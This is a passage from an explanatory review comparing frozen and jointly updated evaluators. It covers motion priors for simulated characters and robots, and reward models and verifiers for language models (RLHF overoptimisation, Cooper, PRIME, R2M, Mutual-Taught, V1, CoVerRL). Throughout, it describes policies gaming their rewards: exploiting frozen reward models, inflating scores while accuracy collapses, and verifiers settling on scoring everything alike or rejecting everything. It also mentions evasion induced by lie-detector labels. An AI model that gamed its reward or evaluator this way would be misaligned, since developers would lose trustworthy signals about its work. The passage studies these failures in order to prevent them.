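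Both groups found that the frozen discriminator did very badly. Cheng and colleagues took each discriminator from the other task, and in their tests the average distance from human movement was even larger than with no motion prior. The frozen generative models did well in both papers, so freezing alone can't explain why the frozen discriminator did so badly.

The comparison between joint AMP and the frozen generative models is closer. Mu and colleagues found equal quality on average, while Cheng and colleagues found that AMP's movements matched human ones best. Mu and colleagues also found AMP much worse than SMP at steering, but Cheng and colleagues report similar task completion for all their steering policies. AMP's results depend a lot on tuning, and each group was comparing its own method with AMP, so small differences between these systems are weak evidence that one is better.

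Dodgeball is more informative because the gap is so large. The recordings showed only running, but the character had to dodge a ball that arrived in under half a second. An ideal discriminator trained on the policy's attempts gives 0 to any movement missing from the recordings, even a useful one. SMP penalises a movement according to its distance from the data, so a jump that resembles running can still earn some style reward. Mu and colleagues suggest instability as a reason for AMP's failure, which is compatible with this explanation.

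SMP also tended to need less experience to learn these tasks, which Mu and colleagues attribute partly to its steadier reward. However, it was slower per step. Training a high-knees walking policy on 600 million samples took 11.5 hours with SMP and 6.2 with AMP, and training the diffusion model itself took up to five hours. On those figures, reusing the diffusion model would never recover the time spent training it, because each new policy also takes longer to train than with AMP. But once the model is trained, the recordings are no longer needed, and one model covers 100 styles for which AMP would need 100 discriminators.

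### Why added noise makes exploitation harder

Mu and colleagues attribute SMP's robustness to its use of noise. Recordings of human movement cover a tiny part of all possible movements, and a model trained only on clean recordings would be unreliable everywhere else. Noisy recordings cover much more, so when the program adds noise to an unfamiliar movement, the result can look like something the model saw in training.

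Suppose, for simplicity, that a movement is a single number, every recording is 0, and the policy's movement is x. The program mixes movement and noise in equal proportions, multiplying both by 0.71. In training, the input was always pure noise multiplied by 0.71, so the ideal model divides by 0.71 to recover the noise. For the policy's movement, this gives the true noise plus x. The squared error is therefore x², so with an ideal model, a movement always scores worse the further it is from the recordings.

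A real network only approximates this, and its accuracy depends on how close the input is to the training inputs. When x = 3 and noise makes up half of the mixture's variance, the average input is three standard deviations from the centre of the training inputs. If noise makes up 90 per cent of the variance, the distance is only one standard deviation and the model should be reliable, but the squared error falls from 9 to 1. If noise makes up 10 per cent, the error rises to 81, but the input is nine standard deviations away, where the network's output could be almost anything.

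Heavy noise therefore gives a more reliable but less sensitive score than light noise, which is a good reason to combine several levels. A policy can exploit SMP only with a movement that produces small errors on average across all three levels, and one large error is enough to make the reward small.

The frozen discriminator had no such training on unfamiliar movements. It learned to distinguish the recordings from one policy's behaviour, and that boundary may be a poor measure of how far a new movement is from human ones. But these experiments changed both the kind of model and the use of noise. Training a discriminator on noisy clips from many policies and then freezing it would help to separate the two effects.

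A frozen generative model isn't enough either. SMILING, an earlier method, also rewards a policy using diffusion models, but in tests by Mu and colleagues its average joint error was 9.2 centimetres, twice that of SMP. They credit SMP's better results to design choices such as its fixed set of noise levels.

### What a model of natural movement misses

A frozen motion model can measure only how typical a movement is. Cheng and colleagues showed this limitation by teaching a humanoid robot to play tennis, using 500 strokes reconstructed from video. The task reward was available only around the moment of contact, and a well-formed swing at the wrong time is useless. They trained each motion prior with and without information about where and when the racket should meet the ball. Without it, no method hit more than 7 per cent of balls. The table shows the results for priors trained with this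 information.

| Training | Balls hit | Average landing error | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8% | 6.2 m | 311 |
| AMP | 59% | 0.82 m | 5.6 |
| SMP | 80% | 0.43 m | 17.9 |
| FMP | 81% | 0.44 m | 14.5 |

AMP again came closest to human movement but hit fewer balls. The results are averages of only three training runs, so the difference between SMP and FMP means little.

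The policy can also change anything the reward doesn't measure. When Cheng and colleagues scored only the lower body in a walking task, the legs still moved naturally and the robot reached every goal. But the upper body's Fréchet distance rose from 17 to 735, because the policy moved the arms and torso in whatever way suited the task. A better generative model wouldn't have prevented this, since the reward left those joints out.

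A frozen model's score also doesn't depend on how often the policy repeats itself. Suppose half of the recordings show forehands and half show backhands, but the policy plays only forehands. A jointly trained discriminator should give forehands 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 0.33, and backhands 1, so the policy would earn more by switching to backhands. In the bookshelf example, the same arithmetic unfairly penalised a robot for always using the left slot, but here variety is part of the goal. A frozen model can score both strokes equally, in which case the policy gains nothing by switching. The discriminator's correction for repetition may explain why AMP had the lowest Fréchet distances, since that measure compares whole distributions of movement. However, AMP also suffered mode collapse, so real discriminators don't always provide this correction.

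Some of the FMP policies settled on the forehand and rarely played a backhand even when commanded to. Cheng and colleagues point out that the reference movement comes from the policy's own movement, so the reward tends to reinforce whatever the policy already does. Adding more noise made the reference follow the command instead. On a scale from 0 (both strokes are equally good) to 1 (the policy plays only one), the imbalance was 0.73 with the least noise and 0.24 with the most. The highest noise level also made the movements slightly less natural, so engineers have to choose the level for each task.

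SMP was much less accurate than AMP on the skipping style, at 65 per cent compared with 98, and the gap is unexplained. The results varied widely between runs, which suggests that some runs learned to skip and others didn't. SMP did much better than AMP at walking with the hands between the legs, with 98 per cent against 69.

Engineers can also freeze most of the evaluator and train only a small part with the policy. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) add a small network to either AMP or a frozen SMP model and train it to favour the recordings most relevant to the current situation, such as recordings of turning when the target is behind the robot. The network learns what is relevant from movements that worked better than expected for the current policy. This creates a feedback loop, so a second training objective ties the network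 to the human recordings. Adding the network improved final performance on all five tasks with both AMP and SMP, though usually by less with SMP.

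## Reward models for language models: frozen, refreshed in rounds or updated at every step

Engineers can compare a character's movements with recordings of people, but no set of examples covers every request a chatbot might receive. Developers of language models therefore mostly ask people to compare answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of Atari games. Unlike Christiano and colleagues, they usually finish the reward model first and keep it frozen while the policy trains.

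### The standard sequence and the KL penalty

This sequence, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that developers have already trained on examples of good answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model is usually a language model too, but with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Finally, the developers freeze it and train the policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the total reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

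R(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here R is the reward model's score, π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. If an answer has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 2.3β. The average of the natural logarithm of π/π₀ over the policy's answers is the KL divergence from the starting policy, in nats.

The policy that maximises this total multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales. Suppose an exploit starts as one answer in 10,000 and scores 3 more than every other answer. With β at 1, it makes up 0.2 per cent of answers after training. With β at 0.5 it makes up 4 per cent, and with β at 0.2 nearly 100 per cent. An excellent answer that started equally rare and had the same score would become just as common.

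### How far a policy can go on a frozen reward model

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take an enormous number of labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the exact numbers are now mostly of historical interest.

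They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, relative to its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

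The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still held.

The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its slope is zero and the gold score is b times d. The score returns to zero when d is e times its value at the peak, which makes the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. For best-of-n, the score returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence.

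In the reinforcement learning runs, a hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while b shrank as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore lets the policy train for longer and reach a higher gold score before the score starts to fall. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of 7.4. If a larger reward model reduces b to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79, at a KL divergence of 20.

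More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Whatever the strength of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, which had the same effect as stopping training sooner. If this holds generally, the penalty doesn't make a frozen reward model more trustworthy, and researchers still have to find where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. The form of the penalty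 can matter too, since Ackermann and colleagues got a clear improvement from measuring drift against a more recent policy.

The gold model is also an idealized substitute for people. Its judgments are always consistent, and the experiments leave out cases where an answer only appears to be what the person wanted. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

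Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too, and that the reinforcement learning curve also fits them, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The best achievable improvement grows roughly as

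√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, letting the policy move further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

They tested the dependence on M using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best score reached. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the formula held exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the improvement by only 40 per cent.

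This limit makes it unlikely that more labels will fix a frozen reward model. But the proof assumes that developers choose the pairs of answers to compare without any information about how good the answers are. Comparing answers from a partly trained policy breaks this assumption, because training has already moved that policy towards answers with high scores. The limit therefore doesn't apply to refreshed reward models, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

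### Refreshing the reward model in rounds

The curve for reinforcement learning gives a rough prediction of what refreshing could achieve. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k rounds and fit a new reward model at the start of each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)). The sum over k rounds is

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

so the rounds add b·d·log k to the gold score. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single frozen reward model has lost its whole gain by d = 7.4. Two rounds covering the same distance would reach a gold score of 2.6, and four rounds 5.1. As Gao and colleagues point out, the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, since it promises more reward for every further division.

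For their 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained in rounds. They collected new comparisons of answers from the latest policies because, as Wolf and colleagues explain, the reward model had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to judge them reliably. They restarted the policy from the original fine-tuned model in each round.

Wolf and colleagues made the first systematic study of overoptimisation in this kind of training. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with 7 billion. Each of four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. With β set to 0.0001, the KL penalty was so weak that a divergence of 200 nats reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02. The results therefore show how well the reward models resisted overoptimisation with almost no help from the penalty.

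The researchers varied what they carried over from one round to the next.

| Carried over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All of them, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or only the newest | Keeping all worked best; the sample did slightly better than the newest alone |
| Reward models | Only the newest, the mean or lowest score of all, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference for small models; the mean and lowest score did much better with larger ones |
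| Starting policy | The original, the latest, or one partway towards the latest | The original was the most reliable and the latest the worst |

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at divergences beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, every way of combining the comparisons prevented this when the policy restarted from the original model. Some overoptimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

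Keeping all the comparisons helped partly because, by the fourth round, that reward model had four times as much data as the others. The version with only the newest comparisons tests the effect of refreshing more cleanly. Its fourth reward model had the same number of comparisons as its first and trained a policy from the same starting point, but the compared answers came from a trained policy. That change alone prevented the collapse. This is strong evidence that labelling the right behaviour matters, although the first reward model may have been very poor because it had only 1,000 comparisons.

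This setting also resembles the retraining tests of McKinney and colleagues, because a restarted policy trained on a reward model fitted only to a more advanced policy's answers. It did well, unlike the two-legged robots. One likely reason is that the original language model already writes sensible answers and has no equivalent of lying on the ground. Restarting may also explain why training on a sample of comparisons from all rounds worked better than training on only the newest, since a restarted policy passes through the older behaviour again. Hu and colleagues found that older behaviour made worse training data, but their robots never went back to it.

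Continuing from the latest policy worked badly. The policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Its answers had become less varied, so even a better reward model had few good alternatives to reinforce. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

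In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, by contrast, policies usually recovered from exploits without a restart. Those experiments used up to 500 short rounds, while Wolf and colleagues used four long ones of 6,000 policy updates each. Corrections may work only if they come before the policy has thoroughly learned the exploit. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, but the comparison is one argument for updating the reward model more than once per training run.

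### Updating at every step with a program that checks answers

People can't label new answers after every policy update, but for many maths problems a program can. *Cooper* uses such a program to train the reward model and the policy in the same loop.

Before joint training, the researchers trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether a solution is correct. It receives the question, the known correct answer and the policy's solution. They trained it on 58,700 solutions on which the rule-based checker Math-Verify and a language model agreed.

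1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model scores them.
2. The policy trains to make solutions with above-average scores more likely.
3. The program picks at random one of the solutions that Math-Verify accepts. This is the positive example.
4. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If Math-Verify accepts the result, the assistant tries again. The rewritten version is the negative example.
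5. The reward model trains to score the positive example above the negative one, with the same loss that the Atari researchers used for human comparisons.

The design uses a checker, Math-Verify, that is reliable when it accepts a solution but not when it rejects one. In a test on about 1,100 solutions, 96 per cent of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of the correct ones, mostly because it failed to recognise answers in unusual formats. Since 28 per cent of the rejected solutions were correct, there is good reason not to use the policy's rejected solutions as negatives.

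The researchers trained two small language models in this way and tested them on five sets of maths problems. The table gives the plain average of the five scores. (For the frozen reward model with Qwen, the paper prints an average of 38.9, which doesn't match the individual scores.)

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
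| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The frozen reward model failed badly in both cases. Around step 120 of the Qwen run, its rewards jumped to nearly 1, the maximum, while accuracy on one test set fell sharply. With an updated reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

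This is a striking demonstration that even an accurate reward model can fail when frozen. The frozen model was right about 89 per cent of the time on the standard test, better than much larger competitors, and it was given the correct answer. The updated version scored about 90 per cent on the same test throughout training, so the test could hardly distinguish a reward model that ruined the policy from one that improved it.

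The case for joint training is weaker than the table suggests. The policy with the frozen reward model reached about 58 per cent on that test set before it collapsed, and the policy with the updated one finished at 58.05. Stopping the frozen run at its peak might have given much the same result, and developers could have found that peak using a set of checked problems. The more obvious alternative is to use Math-Verify as the reward, without any reward model. Training this way never collapsed, and its scores were within about half a point of *Cooper*'s for both models.

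It is also unclear why the updates work. Every negative example is an altered version of a correct solution, so the tricks the policy has discovered never appear in the data as mistakes. The updates may work because the two examples in a pair are similar in style and differ mainly in the final answer. Training on them would push the reward model to compare that answer with the correct one and give less weight to style, which would lower the scores of many tricks at once. The researchers could test this by using the policy's own wrong solutions as negatives, with a better checker to confirm they are wrong.

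The labels depend on outside checks at every step. The method needs problems with known answers, a program that rarely accepts a wrong answer, and an assistant that can produce convincing mistakes. The researchers list the first two requirements as limits on where the method can be used. Assuming that an accepted solution is correct is fairly safe for school maths, but that assumption would need to be tested again for each new kind of task.

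### Scoring every token from the final result

A check of the final answer gives the policy one piece of feedback for a solution that may run to hundreds of words. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a process reward model as one that scores each step of the reasoning. Training one usually requires labels on the steps, from people or from many extra attempts at the rest of the solution, and collecting those throughout reinforcement learning would be far too expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that updates a process reward model using only the correctness of the final answer.

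The reward model in PRIME is a second copy of the language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the reward is

β log(q / q₀)

where q is the probability that the reward model gives to the token and q₀ is the probability from a frozen reference copy. With β at 1, a token that the reward model considers twice as probable as the reference does earns 0.69. One that it considers a quarter as probable earns −1.39.

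The probability of a whole solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithms add up to a score for the whole solution. PRIME converts this score into a probability that the solution is correct and trains the reward model on the checker's grade, 1 or 0. This training produces a reward for each token without token-level labels. At each step, the policy generates several solutions, the checker grades them, and PRIME updates both the reward model and the policy. The policy's reward combines the token rewards with the checker's grade.

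On difficult maths problems, PRIME needed 2.5 times less experience than training on the final verdict alone to reach the same performance, and it finished 6.9 per cent higher. The researchers also compared updating the process reward model online, during policy training, with training it offline beforehand, and concluded that online updates were key to the method's success.

This result is unsurprising given how the method works. The reward model starts as an exact copy of the reference, so at first q equals q₀ and every token's reward is zero. The policy would learn nothing from a reward model frozen at that point, so an offline version needs a separate round of training. Rewards of this type may also go out of date faster than others. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) discusses evidence that they can generalise worse than ordinary reward models when the data shift, possibly because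 they rely more on superficial features of tokens. The ablation is therefore good evidence about PRIME, but it may overstate how much other reward models would gain from updates.

PRIME's reward model can be no better than the checker that labels its data, so Cui and colleagues go too far when they say that updating on the policy's own solutions fundamentally mitigates reward hacking. If the checker accepts a wrong solution, as in the digit puzzle of Moya and colleagues, PRIME trains the reward model to accept it too. Wrong reasoning can also end in the right answer, and every token in it then shares the credit. PRIME's assumption is safe for the final answer when the checker is good, but only roughly true for the steps.

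### Updating without new evidence

A program can't check the answers to most questions that people ask a chatbot. Developers can have another model supply the labels, but that isn't reliably safe. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that using a previously trained detector of false statements to label a reward model's data produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the training conditions. Developers can instead get the labels from the policy and the reward model, while keeping the two as separate networks.

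*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model both the text of an answer and the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers in the policy's last layer as it processes that answer. The researchers had found that answers people rated alike tended to have similar hidden states. At first the reward model relies entirely on the text, and the hidden states gain influence as training continues.

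After each policy update, the program takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the highest. An extra loss term widens the differences between scores. To save computation, the program updates only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states. The table shows results for one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms tested. Each figure is the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer, and the chat figures are adjusted for length.

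| Reward model | Chat (Llama 3 8B) | Summaries (Pythia 2.8B) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Frozen after extra training on labelled pairs | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best in both tasks. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat figure fell to 25.4 per cent, so the policy's hidden states evidently contained something useful. In the fourth row, the reward model trained on its own earlier scores without any additional input, which helped a little with chat but lowered the summary figure by more than eight percentage points.

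R2M's labels also come from the reward model itself. They may still be useful, because the model is more likely to rank the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a group correctly than two random ones. Suppose a reward model ranks 72 per cent of random pairs correctly, about the accuracy of the original one here, and its errors are independent and normally distributed. The highest-scoring of four answers is then better than the lowest-scoring about 85 per cent of the time. Training on such pairs could plausibly reduce random errors, and accuracy on a test set of preferences did rise from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

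Exploits are different because their errors aren't random. As with the robot look-alikes, retraining would label an overrated answer the winner, and the loss term that widens score differences would then increase the error. The policy's internal state might contain signs that something is wrong with the answer, but the labels wouldn't teach the reward model to use them. The same text can also receive a different score after the policy changes, a milder form of what Chen and Pan call rewriting the judge. Huang and colleagues report that R2M allowed larger policy changes without overoptimisation, but their evidence is better scores at the end of training, which doesn't show what would happen in a longer run.

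Mutual-Taught labels preference data for its reward model by assuming, as described earlier, that each policy update improves the answers. It first trains the policy with DPO on pairs ranked by the current reward model. It then has the old and new policies answer the same prompts and trains a new reward model to prefer the new policy's answers.

The assumption contains less outside information than it appears to. Suppose the update follows the exact rule for a KL penalty, multiplying each answer's probability by exp(r/β), where r is the old reward model's score. Take two possible answers to a prompt, A and B, with starting probabilities p(A) and p(B). The new policy gives A and the old one gives B with a probability proportional to

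exp(r(A)/β) · p(A) · p(B)

For the opposite pair, r(B) replaces r(A) and everything else is the same. The starting probabilities cancel, so the share of these pairs in which A counts as the winner is

exp(r(A)/β) / (exp(r(A)/β) + exp(r(B)/β))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the old scores divided by β. A new reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would therefore reproduce the old one, including all its mistakes, on a different scale. In the earlier robot example, look-alikes scored 1.0, real successes scored 0.9 and β was 0.5. A look-alike would win 55 per cent of its comparisons with real successes, both before and after the policy started to get worse.

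Real training doesn't follow the rule exactly, so the labels can contain new information, such as knowledge in the policy's network that the reward model lacks. The results suggest that they do. On a chat benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy rose from 23.1 to 54.1 per cent. Repeated DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2 per cent, despite using more data to train the policy. The reward model's average on RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose from 84.7 to 87.0, nearly all because of a 9.3-point gain in reasoning. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* attributes this gain to the policy's strength in reasoning, which made its before-and-after pairs more informative. In chat and safety, the reward model got worse after the first round and at best returned to its original level after the second.

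The new reward model also worked for another policy. A Mistral model trained with it reached 46.8 per cent on the chat benchmark, against 42.0 with the original reward model. A jointly trained reward model should pass this kind of retraining test, and the result makes it less likely that the reward model and its original policy had merely adapted to each other's quirks.

The safeguards are less convincing because both rely on the current reward model. To decide which version of the policy to keep, the program counts how often the reward model scores each version's answers above those of the previous policy, and it stops if no version wins at least 60 per cent of the time. It then discards pairs in which the reward model clearly scores the old answer higher. These steps can catch a failed update, but not a successful exploit, because its answers get high scores from the reward model. The filter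 may even remove the pairs that would have exposed the exploit, where the old answer was better and the reward model happened to score it higher.

The researchers expect overoptimisation if the rounds continue without limit. People could help detect it by judging a few hundred of the before-and-after pairs in each round, without knowing which answer was new. If the new answers won 70 per cent of the time, the assumption that they are better would be roughly right. If they won less than half the time, every further update would train the reward model in the wrong direction.

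## Verifiers trained together with reasoning models

A language model that can solve maths problems can also act as a verifier if it is prompted with a problem and a finished solution and asked whether the solution is correct. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict or a score. Developers can train one set of weights for both jobs or a separate network for each. Sharing weights saves memory and may help with both jobs, since finding a mistake takes much the same skill as avoiding one, but it also means that every update to the solver changes the verifier.

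Distribution shift affects such verifiers because a model's mistakes change as it improves. Early in training, a model's programs may fail the worked examples in the problem statement, and a verifier can catch these failures by tracing one example through the code. Later programs may pass the examples but contain errors that are harder to see. A verifier trained only on the early programs may have learned to check the examples and little else. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that scored 16 of its own solutions to a coding problem. It gave full marks to 12, although only four were correct, and the one it picked passed the examples but was too slow for large inputs.

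### Practising on current or old solutions

*V1* contains the cleanest comparison of timing so far. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on coding problems that come with tests, using a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As in *Cooper*, this common algorithm reinforces solutions that score above the average of the model's attempts at the same problem.

For each problem, the model writes four solutions, and the tests give each one a label y of 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong. This label is the solver's reward. The same model then reads pairs of these solutions and scores both solutions in each pair from 1 to 10. The program rescales each score to a number v between 0 and 1. Each solution adds half of 1 − |v − y| to the verifier's reward, but only if v is within 0.2 of y.

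Without this cut-off, the verifier learned to score everything 0.5, which always earns half the maximum reward. A verifier that tells right from wrong 60 per cent of the time would earn 0.6 on average by committing to 0 or 1, only slightly more than 0.5. With the cut-off, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so committing has a much larger advantage. Singh and colleagues also leave out pairs in which both solutions are wrong. When they included such pairs, the solver could drift towards empty or trivially wrong programs, which are very easy to judge.

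To test the effect of timing, the researchers trained a second model on the same two tasks, but it practised verification on solutions that the base model had written before training began. Its verifier still kept training throughout, and the intended difference was the age of the solutions it practised on. At test time, each model wrote several solutions to every problem and picked one through a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

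The table's first column of results comes from this test, which Singh and colleagues report in percentage points. The second compares the model that practised on current solutions with a model trained only as a solver and given the same tournament at test time. The last column is the difference between the two.

| Benchmark | Current solutions vs old ones | Current solutions vs no verifier training | Old solutions vs no verifier training |
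|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | +5.2 | +3.6 | −1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | +4.2 | +1.9 | −2.3 |
| CodeContests | +6.1 | +8.9 | +2.8 |

Training on current solutions was better on all three benchmarks. The benchmarks are small, so the gaps in the first column are roughly 15, 6 and 10 problems, and another training run could change them noticeably.

Practice verifying old solutions did not help on average, which suggests that the gains did not come from verifier training in general. However, the solver-only model had an advantage, because it used all eight attempts per problem for solving, while the other two models used four for solving and four for verifying. Practice on old solutions may therefore have had some benefit, but not enough to make up for the lost solving practice. Repetition is unlikely to explain the poor result, because training ran for 150 steps of 64 problems each and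 so covered at most 9,600 of the 24,000 available problems. Few of the old solutions were probably used twice.

It is less clear that the gains came from a better verifier, because the final score depends on the quality of the solutions as well as on the choice between them. Without a tournament, the model trained on current solutions beat the solver-only model by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 points on a single attempt. These gains are about as large as those with the tournament, which suggests that joint training mainly improved the model's programming. The form of the judgement mattered at least as much as the timing. A jointly trained model that scored solutions one at a time did 6.5 to 7.3 points worse than the one that compared pairs.

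The solver's reward in *V1* comes from the tests, so fooling the verifier would not increase it. The comparison therefore measures the harm from outdated training data without the added effect of a policy exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

### Labels from a vote

Most questions don't come with tests, but a majority vote can substitute for them. Zuo and colleagues used one in 2025 in a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that gives this answer earns a reward.

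Using the model's most common answer as the label works better than it sounds, because a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose the model attempts a question 32 times and its most common answer, which is wrong, appears 8 times. If the other 24 attempts are also wrong, they correctly receive no reward, so 75 per cent of the rewards are correct. But training makes the model's answers more alike. Once 28 of the 32 attempts give the same wrong answer, only 12.5 per cent of the rewards are correct.

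Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, measured this effect on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With voting alone, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95 to about 80 per cent, while the share of correct labels stayed around 70 per cent. If every reward is correct when the label is correct, all the wrong rewards came from the 30 per cent or so of questions with wrong labels, and the share of wrong rewards on those questions would have risen from about a sixth to about two thirds.

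*CoVerRL* adds a verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt. Each round of training has five steps.

1. The model attempts a question 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model checks up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. The question stays in training only if more than half of the checks approve.
3. The program takes a solution with the rarest answer, and the model checks it as many times as it checked the majority's solutions. The verifier earns a reward for approving the majority's solutions and rejecting the rare one.
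4. Whenever a check rejects a solution, the model writes six corrected versions, which earn a reward if they reach the majority answer.
5. A joint update trains the shared weights on solving, checking and correcting.

All of these labels come from the model itself. A vote still contains more information than a single attempt, and the rarest answer is more likely to be wrong than the most common one, so the verifier can learn from the contrast between them. But when the majority is wrong, the verifier learns to approve the wrong answer.

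With the verifier, reward accuracy on the same Qwen3 model stayed above 90 per cent, and label accuracy rose from 75 to 88 per cent. Some of the rise in label accuracy comes from discarding questions. Late in training, the verifier was removing nearly half of the wrong cases and about 5 per cent of the right ones. If these rates apply to whole questions and the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, the filter alone raises label accuracy to about 82 per cent. To reach 88 per cent, the votes themselves must have improved to around 79 per cent accuracy. Reward accuracy was somewhat lower for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the three models tested, averaging 87.7 per cent over solving, checking and correcting.

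Pan and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The table gives averages over three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, for the model's first attempts and for its answers after it has checked and possibly corrected them.

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | First attempt | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Voting alone | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| *CoVerRL*, verifier frozen | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| *CoVerRL*, verifier trained but no filter | 34.6% | 36.8% |
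| *CoVerRL*, complete | 36.9% | 38.7% |

The frozen verifier was hardly better than having no verifier, but nobody had trained it to verify before freezing it. On one of the maths benchmarks, the original model solved 53.5 per cent of problems, so approving every solution would have been right that often. The model's verdicts were right 55.8 per cent of the time. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 24.6 and 28.5 per cent. Because the frozen verifier was only slightly more accurate than one that approves everything, the experiment shows that the verifier needs training, but not that it has to be trained alongside the policy. A fairer test would train the verifier on voted labels first and then freeze it.

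The third row separates the causes better. Here the model still practises checking and correcting, but the verifier's verdicts no longer decide which questions it trains on. That practice alone gives about two thirds of the total gain after correction. The filter, through which the verifier affects the solver's reward, adds the remaining two points or so. Most of the improvement in corrected answers could therefore come from extra verifier training in general.

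The verifier got better at judging other models' answers. On RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 58.6 to 70.0. This makes it less likely that the solver and verifier had merely learned to agree with each other.

### A verifier that rejects everything

Pan and colleagues also combined voting with an existing method for checking and revising answers. That method did not balance the verifier's training cases, and the Llama model's verifier ended up rejecting nearly every solution, whether correct or wrong. Accuracy after correction fell from around 45 per cent to almost zero, and accuracy on first attempts later fell sharply too.

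As with the robot success classifiers, imbalanced labels can produce this result. If 80 per cent of the cases are labelled "wrong", a verifier that rejects everything earns 80 per cent of the available reward. If the labels are evenly split, it earns only 50 per cent, so even a mediocre verifier does better.

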